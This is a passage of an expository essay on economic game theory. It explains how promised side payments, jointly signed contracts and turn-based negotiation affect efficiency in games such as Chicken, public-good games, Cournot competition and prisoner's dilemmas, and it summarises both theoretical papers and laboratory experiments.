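Going straight is now dominant for the row player, who would rather crash than pay. The column player sees this and swerves, and never collects the generous payment the row player offered. The row player gets 2 instead of 1, the column player gets 0 instead of 2, and the total falls from 3 to 2.

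The column player could cancel the offer or make a matching one. If each driver promises to pay the other 20 when they swerve and the other goes straight, going straight becomes dominant for both and they crash, for a total payoff of −20. That pair of promises is not an equilibrium either, since a player who foresaw the other's threat would not add their own. No definite pair of promises is stable, because each driver would need at least their solo payoff of 2, for a total of 4, and the best outcome provides only 3.

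### Polluters, duopolists and shared resources

When only one party's action affects the other, Coase's expectation holds. Jackson and Wilkie's example is a steel mill whose output harms a laundry, but Varian's factory and fishery illustrate the point equally well. Left alone, the factory earns 50 and the fishery loses 50. At the efficient output of 5 units, the factory earns 37.5 and the fishery loses 12.5. The fishery can promise the factory 12.5 for cutting its output to 5, which leaves the factory with 50 as before and reduces the fishery's loss to 25.

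Neither firm can improve on this with a different promise. Nothing the fishery does affects the factory's earnings, so the factory has no reason to pay it to change its behaviour. The fishery bears all of the remaining harm and pays the full cost of reducing it, so its best promise is the efficient one. Jackson and Wilkie apply the same analysis to an employer who pays one employee, provided the employer can see what the employee does.

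When two firms sell the same product, the effect of promises depends on how the firms compete. In Bertrand competition, each firm names a price, and customers buy from the cheaper one or split evenly if the prices match. Without promises, the firms undercut each other until neither makes a profit. With promises, they can sustain the monopoly price. Each firm promises that if it undercuts while its rival charges the monopoly price, it will pay the rival half the monopoly profit. A firm that undercuts slightly then earns nearly the whole monopoly profit but has to give half away, so it gains nothing. Neither firm can secure more than half the monopoly profit, because it would have to pay its rival half not to undercut.

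In Cournot competition each firm chooses a quantity, and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is 10 minus total output. Without promises, each firm makes 10/3 units and earns about 11.1. If they restrict output together, they can share a monopoly profit of 25. Now suppose only one firm can make promises. It could bind itself to making exactly 6 units by promising its rival a ruinous sum if it made any other quantity. The rival could then earn at most 4 by entering the market, so promising it 4 to stay out is enough. The price is 4 and revenue is 24, so the promising firm keeps 20, much more than half the monopoly profit. If both firms can make promises and each can secure at least 20, no split of 25 gives both that much, so promises cannot support the monopoly agreement.

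Two people who share a limited resource, such as a fishing ground, usually face the same difficulty as Cournot rivals. Each would like to pay the other to hold back while still using the resource heavily themselves. Voluntary funding of a public good also fails when contributions can be of any size, so the failure in the contribution game does not come from its all-or-nothing choices. In Jackson and Wilkie's example, the value of the good rises with the square root of total contributions, and one person cares about it more than the other. If that person's share of the total benefit is 60%, the efficient outcome yields a net total of 1. The keener person can secure at least 0.6 alone. The other can secure at least 0.64, because they can count on the keener person to contribute something in any case and need only pay for the increase. These amounts add up to more than 1, so the efficient outcome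 cannot give both people what they could secure alone.

### Why a third player helps

With three or more players, Jackson and Wilkie's results are much more favourable. Every Nash equilibrium of the base game survives. Promises can also support any combination of actions that leaves every player at least as well off as some Nash equilibrium does, and each player then receives their base-game payoff from that combination.

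With three players, cancelling another player's promise becomes expensive. Suppose player 1 commits to contributing by promising to pay player 2 and player 3 10 each if player 1 withholds. Withholding would then cost player 1 a total of 20. If player 2 wants to undo this commitment to buy some other behaviour from player 1, player 2 must promise player 1 the full 20 back, but would receive only 10. With two players, cancelling the promise costs nothing, because the player who cancels it is also its only recipient.

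Players who can commit to actions in this way can support good outcomes and punish anyone who tries to change the arrangement. If one player makes an unexpected promise, the others can return to the original Nash equilibrium. In a symmetric game with a symmetric equilibrium, any efficient outcome that treats everyone alike is therefore supportable. This covers symmetric versions of the public-good, shared-resource and Cournot games, where such outcomes are not supportable with two players. Efficiency is still not guaranteed, because every equilibrium of the base game survives, including the one in the public-good game where nobody contributes.

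The third player can be an outsider who takes no action in the game and has no stake in the result. The other two players can promise payments to that person as well as to each other. In the contribution game, this makes it possible to support joint contribution, because the two players get 2 each instead of the 0 each would get without a contract. Jackson and Wilkie compare the outsider to someone holding deposits in escrow. They suggest that where simple promises fail, we should expect to find such bonding agents, along with adjudicators and restrictions on the contracts people may make.

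The protection depends on players acting separately. If all but one of them can coordinate their promises, they can jointly cancel the remaining player's promises, because together they receive everything that player would pay. The group then has something like a solo payoff, and in many settings these group payoffs again add up to more than the game can provide. For example, a bondholder who makes a side deal with one of the two players brings back the original problem.

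A wider choice of promises also helps in some settings with several players. Jackson and Wilkie consider two principals who want two agents to coordinate in opposite ways. Prat and Rustichini had studied a model in which principals could promise money only to agents. Their results imply that the principals in this game would randomise their offers and miss the efficient outcome. If principals can also make promises to one another, and agents can make promises too, the efficient outcome can be supported. In the two-player contribution game, by contrast, a wider choice destroys the efficient promises.

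### Promised payments in the laboratory

Economists had already tested one-sided bargains of Coase's kind in the laboratory. *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005), a working paper published as an article in 2007, reports that people in those experiments generally agreed on efficient side payments when only one of them controlled the outcome. A prisoner's dilemma is harder because each person must pay the other. Experimenters usually call the efficient action cooperating and the alternative defecting.

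Andreoni and Varian (1999), in *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, were the first to test such payments in a prisoner's dilemma experiment. Their participants played the ordinary game and then a version in which each could first offer to pay the other for cooperating. One player got 6 from joint cooperation and 3 from joint defection, and the other got 7 and 4. A player who defected on a cooperator got 9 or 11, depending on their role, and the cooperator got 0. In the subgame-perfect equilibrium, the players offer each other 4 and 3 and then both cooperate. According to Charness and colleagues, the cooperation rate was 26% without offers and 50% with them. Andreoni and Varian considered this encouraging, though they found some evidence that tastes for cooperation and equity affected people's choices.

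With offers of exactly 4 and 3, both players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If offers must be whole numbers, there is a second equilibrium with offers of 5 and 4, which make cooperating strictly better for both. Charness and colleagues wanted a harder test, so they chose three games in which joint cooperation and joint defection are both equilibria after suitable payments, and the players still have to coordinate on one. In their Game 1, for example, suppose player 1 promises to pay 12 if player 2 cooperates, and player 2 promises to pay 16 if player 1 cooperates. The table shows the payoffs before and after these promises.

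| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 40, 52 → 44, 48 | 8, 60 → 24, 44 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 52, 8 → 40, 20 | 28, 24 → 28, 24 |

Player 1 can gain 12 in the original game by defecting on a cooperator, so player 2 must offer at least 12. Player 2 can gain 8, so player 1 must offer at least 8. Any offers from 8 to 16 by player 1 and from 12 to 20 by player 2 are compatible with joint cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Player 1 can't always save money by lowering an offer of 12 to 11, because player 2 can plan to defect unless offered the full 12. This plan is credible because joint defection is also an equilibrium of the game that follows. The range of possible payments leaves room for some implicit bargaining.

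The experiment took place at the University of California, Santa Barbara, in nine sessions of 16 people. Each of the three games had two sessions with payments and one without. Participants played 25 rounds, with roles and partners changing at random within groups of four. The researchers recruited people with high grades or a background in mathematics or science to make the predicted payments more likely, so the results may overstate how well other people would do.

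| | Cooperation without payments | Cooperation with payments | Both cooperate, after payments compatible with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Game 1** | 15.8% | 53.9% | 54% |
| **Game 2** | 17.5% | 68.1% | 60% |
| **Game 3** | 10.8% | 42.9% | 29% |

The first two columns count individual choices, while the last counts only pairs whose offers were compatible with joint cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Payments raised cooperation sharply in every game, but many of these pairs still did not reach joint cooperation, and in Game 3 most did not. Game 3 also offered the smallest gain from joint cooperation, which raised the total payoff by 20, compared with 40 in the other two games. For some such offers in Game 3, the theory also allows joint defection.

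The size of the offers affected cooperation in ways the theory does not predict. Cooperation was 18 to 38 percentage points higher when the offers made both players strictly better off cooperating with a cooperator than when they left at least one player indifferent. Charness and colleagues compare an offer that only just covers the temptation to defect to an insultingly low offer in the ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the split, leaving both with nothing. Rejecting such an offer costs the recipient little and hurts the person who made it. This counts against the reasoning that led players in the contribution game to promise exactly 2, since real people might want more than indifference.

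Identical offers also worked well. Among suitable offers in Game 1, both players cooperated in 77% of cases when the two offers were identical, 52% when the offers narrowed the gap between the players' payoffs, and 40% when they widened it. The 77% and 40% figures come from only 22 and 20 cases, but widening the gap gave the worst results in all three games. A concern for equality does not fully explain the pattern, because narrowing the gap made people more likely to cooperate only when it favoured them. The amount a person stood to receive also affected their choice, but the amount they had promised to pay had no detectable effect.

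These experiments show that people can often, but not reliably, use promised payments to escape a prisoner's dilemma. They do not test the failure that Jackson and Wilkie predict, because participants could pay only for the other person's cooperation. Nobody could promise to return a payment they were offered, or to pay the other person if they themselves cooperated.

The payoffs in the experiments would not have produced that failure anyway. In Andreoni and Varian's game, each player gains as much by defecting on a cooperator as by defecting on a defector, and in the three games of Charness and colleagues, each player gains less by defecting on a cooperator than on a defector. Based on the modified solo payoffs, joint cooperation can be supported in all four games even when players can promise anything they like. In Andreoni and Varian's game, the solo payoffs are 5 and 8, which add up to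 exactly the 13 that joint cooperation yields.

The contribution game would distinguish between the two accounts. If players may pay only for each other's contributions, there is an equilibrium in which each promises 2 and then contributes, but if they may promise anything, no efficient equilibrium exists. A direct test would have people play the game under both rules and see whether the wider choice of promises makes them worse off.

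## Contracts that need everyone's signature

If only one player in the contribution game can promise payments, that player does best by not contributing and paying the other to contribute, which reduces the total payoff from 4 to 3. A contract that both players sign can also require the other player to pay, because that player has agreed to it. The player who writes the contract can therefore have both players contribute and collect the gain as a payment from the other.

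### One offer, take it or leave it

Suppose the row player can make a single offer, and if the column player refuses, they play the base game without a contract. The row player offers the 2.5 contract and also requires the column player to pay 2 for signing, whatever happens afterwards.

| | Column contributes | Column withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | 4, 0 | 3.5, −0.5 |
| **Row withholds** | 3.5, −0.5 | 2, −2 |

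Contributing is still dominant for both players, because the extra payment is fixed. If the column player signs, the row player gets 4 and the column player gets 0. The column player would also get 0 by refusing, so they are indifferent. With a payment of 1.99 they would be strictly better off signing, so the row player can get at least very close to 4.

The same reasoning gives a general bound. Let $W$ be the largest total payoff in the base game and $d_j$ player $j$'s disagreement payoff. No player will sign for less than their disagreement payoff, so a proposer $i$ can get at most

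$$W - \sum_{j \neq i} d_j$$

To reach this amount, the proposer writes a penalty contract for the efficient outcome and adds fixed payments that leave every other player with exactly $d_j$. A wasteful contract would reduce the total without reducing what the others require, so the proposer would bear the loss. In Geffner and colleagues' game, for example, the efficient total is 7 and the column player gets 0 without a contract. A row player who makes the only offer can therefore pay the column player 3 instead of 6 and keep all 7.

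If the base game has several equilibria, the bound depends on which one the players expect after a refusal. The largest total payoff in the lopsided game of Chicken is 3. If both drivers expect the column player to swerve when there is no contract, the column player's disagreement payoff is 0 and the row player can get 3. If they expect the row player to swerve, the column player's disagreement payoff is 2 and the row player can get only 1. The outcome is efficient either way, whereas no definite pair of unilateral promises was stable in that game.

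People may reject an offer that leaves them with nothing. One way to limit what the proposer takes is to restrict the offers they can make. In *Efficiency in strategic form games*, Li and Schweinzer (2013) let a randomly chosen player propose a single number, which determines how the players will share their total payoff in every outcome. If anyone refuses, they play the original game. One value gives an equal split of every total, which in the contribution game produces exactly the payoffs of the 2.5 contract. In a symmetric two-player game, no value gives the proposer more than half of the efficient total.

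An accepted rule can still leave a bad equilibrium in place. In one of Li and Schweinzer's examples, both players get 5 if they cooperate and 4 if neither does. If only one cooperates, an equal split gives each 3.5. Joint cooperation and joint defection are then both equilibria.

The argument for efficiency also requires that only one agent can propose contracts. *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) studies learning agents in games with many steps and finds that equilibria can be inefficient if two or more agents can propose. An agent can use its own contract to steer the game towards situations where it would do well by rejecting the other's proposal, and so get better terms.

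### A right to refuse payments is not enough

Recipients in Jackson and Wilkie's model can cancel a promised payment only by promising the money back. Yamada (2003), in *Games with Bilateral Contracts on Side Payments*, lets them refuse the payment directly and applies this rule to the same contribution game. Both players simultaneously announce what they will pay at each outcome and at which outcomes they will accept payment. Even with this right to refuse, they cannot sustain joint contribution.

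To see why, suppose the players agree on payments that make both of them contribute. Their shares add up to 4, so at least one player, say the row player, gets no more than 2. The row player would gain by withholding unless they then owed the column player something, so the column player must have agreed to accept a payment in that case. The row player can take advantage of this by refusing all payments from the column player and promising only 1.5 if they withhold while the column player contributes.

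If the column player contributes, the row player now gets 2.5 by withholding and 2 by contributing. Withholding was already better for the row player when the column player withholds, so it is now dominant. The column player then gets −1 + 1.5 = 0.5 by contributing and 0 by withholding, so the column player contributes and the row player gets 2.5.

The column player's mistake was to accept a payment without fixing its size. Yamada next allows acceptance to depend on what the other player has promised, so the column player can accept the agreed payments and reject any others. With two players, this is enough to support an efficient outcome if each player gets at least as much as in some equilibrium of the base game in which nobody randomises. For any number of players, Yamada obtains efficiency with a stronger rule that is very close to requiring everyone's signature, under which all payments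 lapse unless everyone accepts everything.

This arrangement can also work within players' budgets. As long as the agreed division leaves nobody with a negative payoff, no player has to promise more at any outcome than they earn there. By contrast, Jackson and Wilkie's favourable results for three or more players assume that players can promise any amount.

### Voting at the same time

A contract with several responders raises a difficulty that a contract with one responder does not. Suppose three people can each contribute to a public good. Contributing costs 3 and gives each of the three people 2, including the contributor. Each contributor loses 1 on their own contribution, so withholding is dominant and everyone gets 0. If all three contributed, each would get 6 − 3 = 3.

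A contract that makes anyone who withholds pay 1 to each of the others would solve the problem, since the total penalty of 2 exceeds the 1 a player gains by withholding. The three players vote on it at the same time, and it takes effect only if all three sign. As with the two-player 2.5 contract, everyone rejecting is an equilibrium, because one player's vote changes nothing if another player rejects, and subgame perfection does not rule this equilibrium out.

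*Preplay Losing Contracts* (2026) applies such contracts to prisoner's dilemmas with many players and recommends making a contract effective only if everyone signs. It calls signing a dominant strategy under this rule, but signing is only weakly dominant, because it makes no difference when somebody else refuses. The outcome where everyone refuses is therefore ruled out if players avoid weakly dominated actions.

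Another refinement allows for occasional voting mistakes. If each of the other two players signs by accident 1% of the time, both do so once in 10,000 votes, and signing raises a player's expected payoff by 3/10,000. That gain rules out universal rejection in theory, but even a slight cost of signing would outweigh it.

Voting in sequence removes the problem more convincingly. If the others have signed, the last voter signs too, because signing yields 3 and refusing yields 0. The second voter foresees this and signs, and so does the first. *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract* (Okada, 2018) uses this kind of sequential acceptance. Requiring that no group of players could all gain by changing their votes together also rules out universal rejection, since all three voters would gain by signing.

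When players make competing proposals, they can also fail to agree even if no one makes a mistake. In the two-player contribution game, suppose the row player proposes a version of the 2.5 contract that leaves them with 3 and the column player with 1, and the column player proposes the reverse. Each can insist by signing only their own proposal or give way by signing both. If both insist, neither contract takes effect and both get 0. If both give way, the extra payments cancel and each gets 2. If only one insists, that player gets 3 and the other gets 1.

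This signing stage has an equilibrium in which each player insists half the time. Insisting and giving way then both yield an average payoff of 3/2. The players sign no contract a quarter of the time, even though giving way is never weakly dominated.

### Ellingsen and Paltseva's model

*Confining the Coase Theorem* (Ellingsen and Paltseva, 2016) studies a contract stage in which several players can propose contracts and the players choose which ones to sign. It includes the case where participation is voluntary.

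1. Each player decides whether to take part in the negotiations.
2. Each participant proposes contracts, which state who pays whom for every combination of actions. A participant can ask for money as well as offer it.
3. The participants decide independently which proposals to sign. A contract binds only if everyone who might pay or receive money under it has signed.
4. All players, including those who stayed out, play the base game under whatever contracts are in force.

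Compulsory participation removes the first step. *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (Goranko and Turrini, 2018) describes an earlier draft of the model, in which contracts can also depend on the probabilities players use when they randomise. An efficient outcome can then arise in some equilibrium if it gives every player at least their worst Nash equilibrium payoff in the base game. In the two-player contribution game, this covers every division of 4 that gives each player at least 0. No efficient division can survive in that game if the players make unilateral promises.

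However, other equilibria remain in which players fail to sign a contract that would benefit them all. Ellingsen and Paltseva rule these out with consistent equilibrium, a concept Bernheim and Ray introduced in 1989. It works backwards through the stages. At each stage, it takes the equilibria that are still possible given how the players will behave later, and discards any that another Pareto-dominates.

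The comparison includes only equilibria, so it does not assume efficiency from the start. In the contribution game without a contract, joint withholding survives because it is the only equilibrium. If the players can sign the plain 2.5 contract, refusal does not survive, because signing is also an equilibrium and better for both.

The earlier pair, who each insist half the time and average 1.5, show why two players must reach an efficient outcome. They could both have proposed the plain 2.5 contract and earned 2 each. Both proposing it is an equilibrium, because a player who proposed something else could not withdraw the other player's copy. Signing that copy would still be an equilibrium, and no other outcome is better for both players. Since both earn more this way than in the standoff, the selection rule discards the standoff at the proposal stage. The same reasoning applies to any other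 inefficient outcome, since some contract would give both players more.

The reasoning holds for any number of players as long as everyone has to take part, but it requires players to be good at finding equilibria that suit them all. Okada describes consistent equilibrium as a strong solution concept, and many pairs in the experiments of Charness and colleagues did not reach a cooperative equilibrium that was open to them.

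### Staying out of the negotiation

Two players also reach an efficient outcome when participation is voluntary. If one stays away, the other has nobody to sign a contract with, so the player who stays away gets no more than the disagreement payoff. But if one of three players stays away, the other two can still sign a contract, and the absent player may benefit from it.

In the three-player game, two signatories who both contribute get 4 − 3 = 1 each. Without a contract they would get 0, so they have good reason to sign. The outsider contributes nothing and gets 4.

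| Participants | Each signatory gets | Each outsider gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 3 | – | 9 |
| Two | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| One or none | – | 0 | 0 |

With two signatories, nobody gains by changing their decision. The outsider would drop from 4 to 3 by joining, and a signatory would drop from 1 to 0 by leaving. Full participation is not an equilibrium, because any of the three could leave and get 4. Dividing the gain differently does not help, because each player needs at least 4 units to stay, or 12 in total, and the game provides only 9.

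The two signatories cannot credibly threaten to sign nothing unless the third joins, because once the third has stayed away, they get 1 each if they sign and 0 each if they don't.

Each player would rather be the outsider, and the three may not know which of them will stay out. In one equilibrium where they all behave alike, each participates with probability 2/3. All three then participate about 30% of the time, and fewer than two do about 26% of the time. The average payoff is about 1.8 each, compared with 3 under full agreement.

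Ellingsen and Paltseva conclude that with more than two players, voluntary participation can leave every consistent equilibrium inefficient, so groups tend to provide too little of a public good. *Contracting with Externalities and Outside Options* (2004) reaches a related result for players who form coalitions over time. If what a player gets by leaving does not depend on what the others do, an efficient equilibrium exists when the players are patient enough. If it does depend on them, as the outsider's payoff of 4 depends entirely on the other two players, every equilibrium of the type studied may be inefficient.

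Ellingsen and Paltseva point out that free-riding on other people's agreements can be avoided if individuals do not have the sole right to decide all their actions. For example, if a group of fishers owns a fishing ground jointly, someone who stays away from the negotiation cannot simply keep fishing while the others cut back.

### Approaching the outsider later

The waste in the three-player game would disappear if the two signatories could still make a deal with the outsider. Contributing would cost the outsider 3 and return 2, so the signatories could secure a third contribution by paying slightly more than 1. That contribution would give each signatory another 2. The waste therefore lasts only if the outsider can remain unavailable for a deal.

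Avinash Dixit and Mancur Olson argued in 2000 that truly voluntary participation undermines the Coase theorem. In *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem* (2011), Ellingsen and Paltseva define "voluntary" in two parts. First, a player can commit to ignoring other people's offers for as long as they like. Second, a player who does so cannot make an offer of their own beforehand. Ellingsen and Paltseva regard the first part as uncontroversial and the second as debatable. An outsider who could make an offer and then ignore everyone else's would be in the position of a take-it-or-leave-it proposer, who has reason to offer an efficient contract.

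Okada considers the case where the negotiators can return to the outsider. He uses an example from Ellingsen and Paltseva in which four players each have $M$ units of money, and every unit contributed gives 0.4 units to each player. If all four contribute everything, each gets $1.6M$. If one stays out, the other three contribute and get $1.2M$ each, while the outsider gets $2.2M$. The total is then $5.8M$ instead of $6.4M$, so all four can gain by renegotiating. If they divide the $0.6M$ gain equally, the outsider gets $2.35M$ and the others get $1.35M$ each.

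The result is efficient, but holding out now looks even more attractive. Okada's model addresses this by letting outsiders join in any round while a provisional contract is in place. After each provisional agreement, there is a small chance that negotiations end and the players have to carry out that agreement. He considers Markov perfect equilibria, in which behaviour depends only on who has joined and which contract is in force. If the chance of ending is small enough, there is an efficient such equilibrium in which everyone joins at once. Under a further condition on how much groups gain by combining, everyone eventually joins in every such equilibrium.

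The provisional contract is also the outsider's fallback in the next round, so participants who expect the outsider to return have a reason not to commit to generous contributions in the meantime.

Returning to the outsider does not always work, even with two players. In an example from Ellingsen and Paltseva's 2011 paper, two families live on an island without electricity. A high-quality cable costs 32 and is worth 24 to each family. A low-quality cable costs 25 and is worth 20 to each. If the families buy together, they gain 48 − 32 = 16 from the high-quality cable, or 8 per family, and 40 − 25 = 15 in total from the low-quality one.

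Suppose family A refuses to contribute, knowing that family B can buy a cable and negotiate access afterwards. The two families will then split the value of A's access equally. B gets 24 − 32 + 12 = 4 from the better cable and 20 − 25 + 10 = 5 from the cheaper one, so it buys the cheaper one. A then gets 10 instead of the 8 it would have received by taking part from the beginning.

The better cable costs 7 more and is worth 8 more to the two families together. But B would pay the full 7 and receive only 6 of the benefit, because A would keep half the increase in the value of its own access. The cable's quality is fixed by the time the families negotiate again. In Okada's model, by contrast, the players do not act until negotiations end, so an incomplete agreement does not hurt them while they are still negotiating.

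The same problem can arise in larger groups. Ellingsen and Paltseva model a club whose members pay for a shared facility and later sell access to outsiders. With ten people and a negligible fixed cost, full participation would give the facility a quality of 20. If outsiders can keep 60% of the value of access, the formula gives a club of seven and a quality of 16.4. The total payoff falls by only about 3%, because the club can still charge outsiders for part of what they gain. In the three-player game, where the outsider pays nothing, the total falls by a third.

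### Refusing to go ahead without everyone

In an experiment published in 2009, Michael Kosfeld, Akira Okada and Arno Riedl had groups of four play a public-good game in which they could first form a voluntary institution. According to Okada's summary, participants were reluctant to put an institution into effect if somebody had stayed out. On average, about 75% of the institutions that formed included all four people.

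This reluctance can make joining worthwhile. In the three-player game, suppose the other two go ahead without a player with probability $q$. That player gets $4q$ on average by staying out and 3 by joining, so staying out is better only if $q$ is greater than 3/4. By refusing to go ahead, the other two each give up 1, which is irrational in a single game between people who care only about their own payoffs. But if people expect others to refuse anyway, the threat is credible. The experiment therefore weakens the prediction that agreements will be partial, though a quarter of the successful institutions still left someone out.

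### Contracts that harm people who do not sign

The outsider in the public-good game benefits from the contract. In other settings, the signatories gain by taking something from outsiders, as when two competing firms agree to charge their customers a monopoly price.

In 1987, Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton analysed a case of this kind, in which a seller and a buyer sign a contract before a rival seller arrives. Suppose, for example, that a buyer values a product at 10 and the existing seller can make it for 6. A rival will arrive whose cost is equally likely to be 1 or 5. Without a contract, the rival wins the sale by charging 6, the lowest price the existing seller could match. The buyer gets 4 and the existing seller gets 0.

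The buyer and the existing seller can instead agree on a price of 6, with a penalty of 4 if the buyer goes elsewhere. The rival must now charge no more than 2 to win the sale. A rival with a cost of 1 will do so, earning 1 instead of 5, and the existing seller collects the penalty. A rival with a cost of 5 cannot compete, so the buyer buys from the existing seller, whose cost is 6. On average, the existing seller gains 2, so it can pay the buyer 1 for signing. The rival loses 2.5 on average, and the total payoff falls by 0.5 because the existing seller sometimes makes the product when the rival could make it for less.

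A contract can also exploit the harm a person would suffer by refusing it. Suppose a supplier offers a machine to two competing firms in separate contracts. If only one firm buys it, that firm gains 5 at the other's expense. If both buy, the advantages cancel out. Each machine costs 3 to make, so the efficient outcome is to make none.

The supplier can nevertheless charge each firm almost 5. A firm that refuses loses 5 if its competitor buys, so it prefers to pay. It also prefers to pay if its competitor does not buy, because the advantage it gains is worth 5. Both firms therefore sign. The supplier makes a profit of nearly 4, each firm loses nearly 5, and the total payoff is −6.

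Everyone has signed a contract here, but neither firm could block the sale to the other by refusing its own contract. If every sale required the consent of all three parties, either firm could keep its payoff at 0 by refusing, and the supplier could not sell the machines at a profit.

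## Negotiating in turns or in small steps

When two players announce their promises at the same time, each can hold out for their solo payoff, and the game may not yield enough for both. Requiring signatures removes this problem by giving each player a veto. Changing the timing of the promises can also remove it, even without signatures.

### Replying last

In *Alternate contracts for side payments*, Yamada lets the two players make their promises in turn before they play. The player who replies last can secure their solo payoff by cancelling the other's promise and adding one of their own. The player who goes first cannot guarantee theirs, because the other can still respond. The total payoff therefore has to cover only one solo payoff instead of two.

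In the lopsided game of Chicken, each driver's solo payoff is 2. The efficient equilibrium, in which the row player swerves, gives the row player 1 and the column player 2. Suppose the row player promises first. They can still promise to pay 20 if they swerve and the column player goes straight, but the column player can now promise to return the 20 and commit to going straight. The row player gains nothing from the offer, so the efficient equilibrium survives.

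Taking turns also restores joint contribution. The row player first promises to pay the column player 1 if both contribute, and 3.5 if only the column player contributes. The column player then promises to pay the row player 1.5 if only the row player contributes.

| | Column contributes | Column withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | 1, 3 | 0.5, 2.5 |
| **Row withholds** | 0.5, 2.5 | 0, 0 |

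Contributing is now dominant for both players. No other reply would get the column player more than 3. If they contribute, they get at most 3, because their own promises can only reduce their payoff. If they always withhold, the total is at most 3 and the row player can guarantee at least 0, which leaves at most 3 for the column player. The row player cannot get more than 1, because the column player can always secure 3, or very nearly 3, out of a total of 4.

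The player with the last word gets 3 and the other gets 1. Goranko and Turrini find the same advantage in Yamada's general results. They compare the second player to a dictator, because that player can both respond to the other's promise and end the negotiation.

### Offers that require a matching offer

Goranko and Turrini study longer negotiations, in which two players take turns until both pass. A payment can depend only on what its recipient does. With this kind of offer, players can get stuck at the start, as in this prisoner's dilemma:

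| | Column contributes | Column withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **Row withholds** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

The row player would have to pay the column player more than 3 to contribute, because the column player gets 3 when both withhold. The row player would then withhold and keep less than 5 − 3 = 2, compared with 3 if they had offered nothing. The column player is in the same position, so neither wants to make the first offer.

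In *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers*, Goranko and Turrini (2013) let a player make an offer that takes effect only if the other player makes a specified offer in return. Suppose the row player offers the column player 3.5 for contributing, on condition that the column player offers the same in return. The next table shows the original payoffs, the payoffs if only the row player's offer applied, and the payoffs once the column player accepts.

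| | Column contributes | Column withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Row contributes** | 4, 4 → 0.5, 7.5 → 4, 4 | 0, 5 → 0, 5 → 3.5, 1.5 |
| **Row withholds** | 5, 0 → 1.5, 3.5 → 1.5, 3.5 | 3, 3 → 3, 3 → 3, 3 |

If only the row player's half were in force, the row player would withhold, the column player would contribute, and the row player would get 1.5. With both halves in force, contributing is dominant for each player and both get 4. If the column player rejects the proposal, both halves lapse, so the row player risks nothing by making it. Goranko and Turrini use payments of 3 in their version, which would leave a player indifferent when the other withholds.

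The right to withdraw an offer has much the same effect. The row player can make an ordinary offer, wait for a matching one and withdraw it if none arrives, though this causes some delay.

If players can neither attach conditions to their offers nor withdraw them, the player who goes first may do worse than if they had waited. In one of Goranko and Turrini's games, if each player always makes the offer that is best for them at that moment, they reach an outcome worth 14 in total whoever starts. The row player gets about 6 by going first and 9 by going second, while the column player gets 5 and about 8. Each therefore wants the other to start, but if both wait, the outcome doesn't improve.

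Conditional offers do not guarantee efficiency. In another of their examples, the best outcome is worth 7 in total, but the players settle for 3 each. If the first player proposes anything else, even 3.5 each, the second rejects it and demands 5 from then on, leaving the first player 2. If the second player rejects the 3–3 deal, the first player demands 5 from then on, leaving the second 2. Both therefore accept 3. These threats work because each player's demands depend on what has happened so far. Goranko and Turrini prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium is efficient if each player instead has a fixed minimum they will accept. If delay also reduces payoffs, players with fixed minimums agree at once.

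### A vote to void every promise

Geffner and colleagues return to their game in which joint B pays the row player 10 and the column player −3, joint A pays both 0, and any mismatch pays both −2. If the row player promises slightly more than 1, that is enough to keep the column player at joint B. Geffner and colleagues argue that the row player has no reason to promise more, which leaves the column player with about −2. The column player would have been better off if neither player could make promises.

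One remedy is a rollback option, which lets each player vote on whether to keep the promises after they are made. A single vote against cancels all of them, and the players play the original game. With this option, the following plan is a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The row player promises to pay 6 if both play B. Both vote to keep the promise and play B, for payoffs of 4 and 3. If the row player promises anything else, both vote to cancel it and play A, so the row player cannot gain by offering less.

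With rollback, players in any finite game can reach any split of the largest total payoff, as long as it gives each player more than some equilibrium of the base game does.

The split of 4 and 3 depends on how the players would vote after a smaller offer. Suppose the row player promises to pay 3.5 if both play B, and 2.5 if the row player plays A while the column player plays B. B is then dominant for the column player, and the row player also plays B, so the row player gets 6.5 and the column player gets 0.5. The column player prefers 0.5 to the 0 that follows a rollback, so voting to void is an equilibrium only for the same reason that mutual refusal to sign was. If players avoid weakly dominated votes, the outcome is still efficient, but the row player can keep almost the whole gain.

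Geffner and colleagues consider rollback unrealistic because it lets players nullify other people's binding contracts. The objection is fair if a promise binds as soon as someone makes it. But people often exchange drafts that bind nobody until everyone has signed, and a rollback vote after a round of drafts amounts to the signing.

*Contractual Chains* also finds a use for cancellation when some players cannot contract directly with those whose actions affect them. If a chain of possible contracts connects all the players, some set of negotiating rules leads to nearly efficient equilibria. A critical feature of those rules is that players can form or cancel contracts in sequence.

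### Promises in small steps

In Geffner and colleagues' main proposal, every promise is binding but limited in size. The players first set a cap, $\delta$, and then proceed in rounds.

1. Each player promises payments for any outcomes they choose. They can promise money to other players or promise to destroy it. In one round, a player can promise at most $\delta$ in total for each outcome.
2. Everyone sees the promises, which change the payoffs of the game.
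3. The players vote. If all of them want to continue, they start another round.
4. Otherwise they play the game with all the promises made so far.

Unlike rollback, a vote to stop does not undo anything.

Suppose the cap in the game above is 1. In each of six rounds, the row player promises the column player another 1, to be paid if both play B. The payoffs from the other three outcomes stay the same.

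| Promises so far | Payoffs if both play B |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10, −3 |
| 1 | 9, −2 |
| 2 | 8, −1 |
| 3 | 7, 0 |
| 4 | 6, 1 |
| 5 | 5, 2 |
| 6 | 4, 3 |

After the sixth round the players stop, and both play B. If anyone departs from the plan before then, they stop immediately and both play A, which gives each of them 0 or less.

This threat works only if joint A is still an equilibrium after the departure. At joint A each player gets 0, and a player who switches to B alone gets −2. The row player could use a round to try to break this equilibrium by promising to pay the column player 1 for playing B while the row player plays A. The column player would then get −1 by switching, which is still worse than 0. The row player could instead promise to destroy 1 of their own payoff at joint A, but the remaining −1 is still better than the −2 they would get by switching. Either promise reduces the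 loss from switching from 2 to 1, and the other player ends the negotiation before a second round can eliminate it. The column player's options are equally limited.

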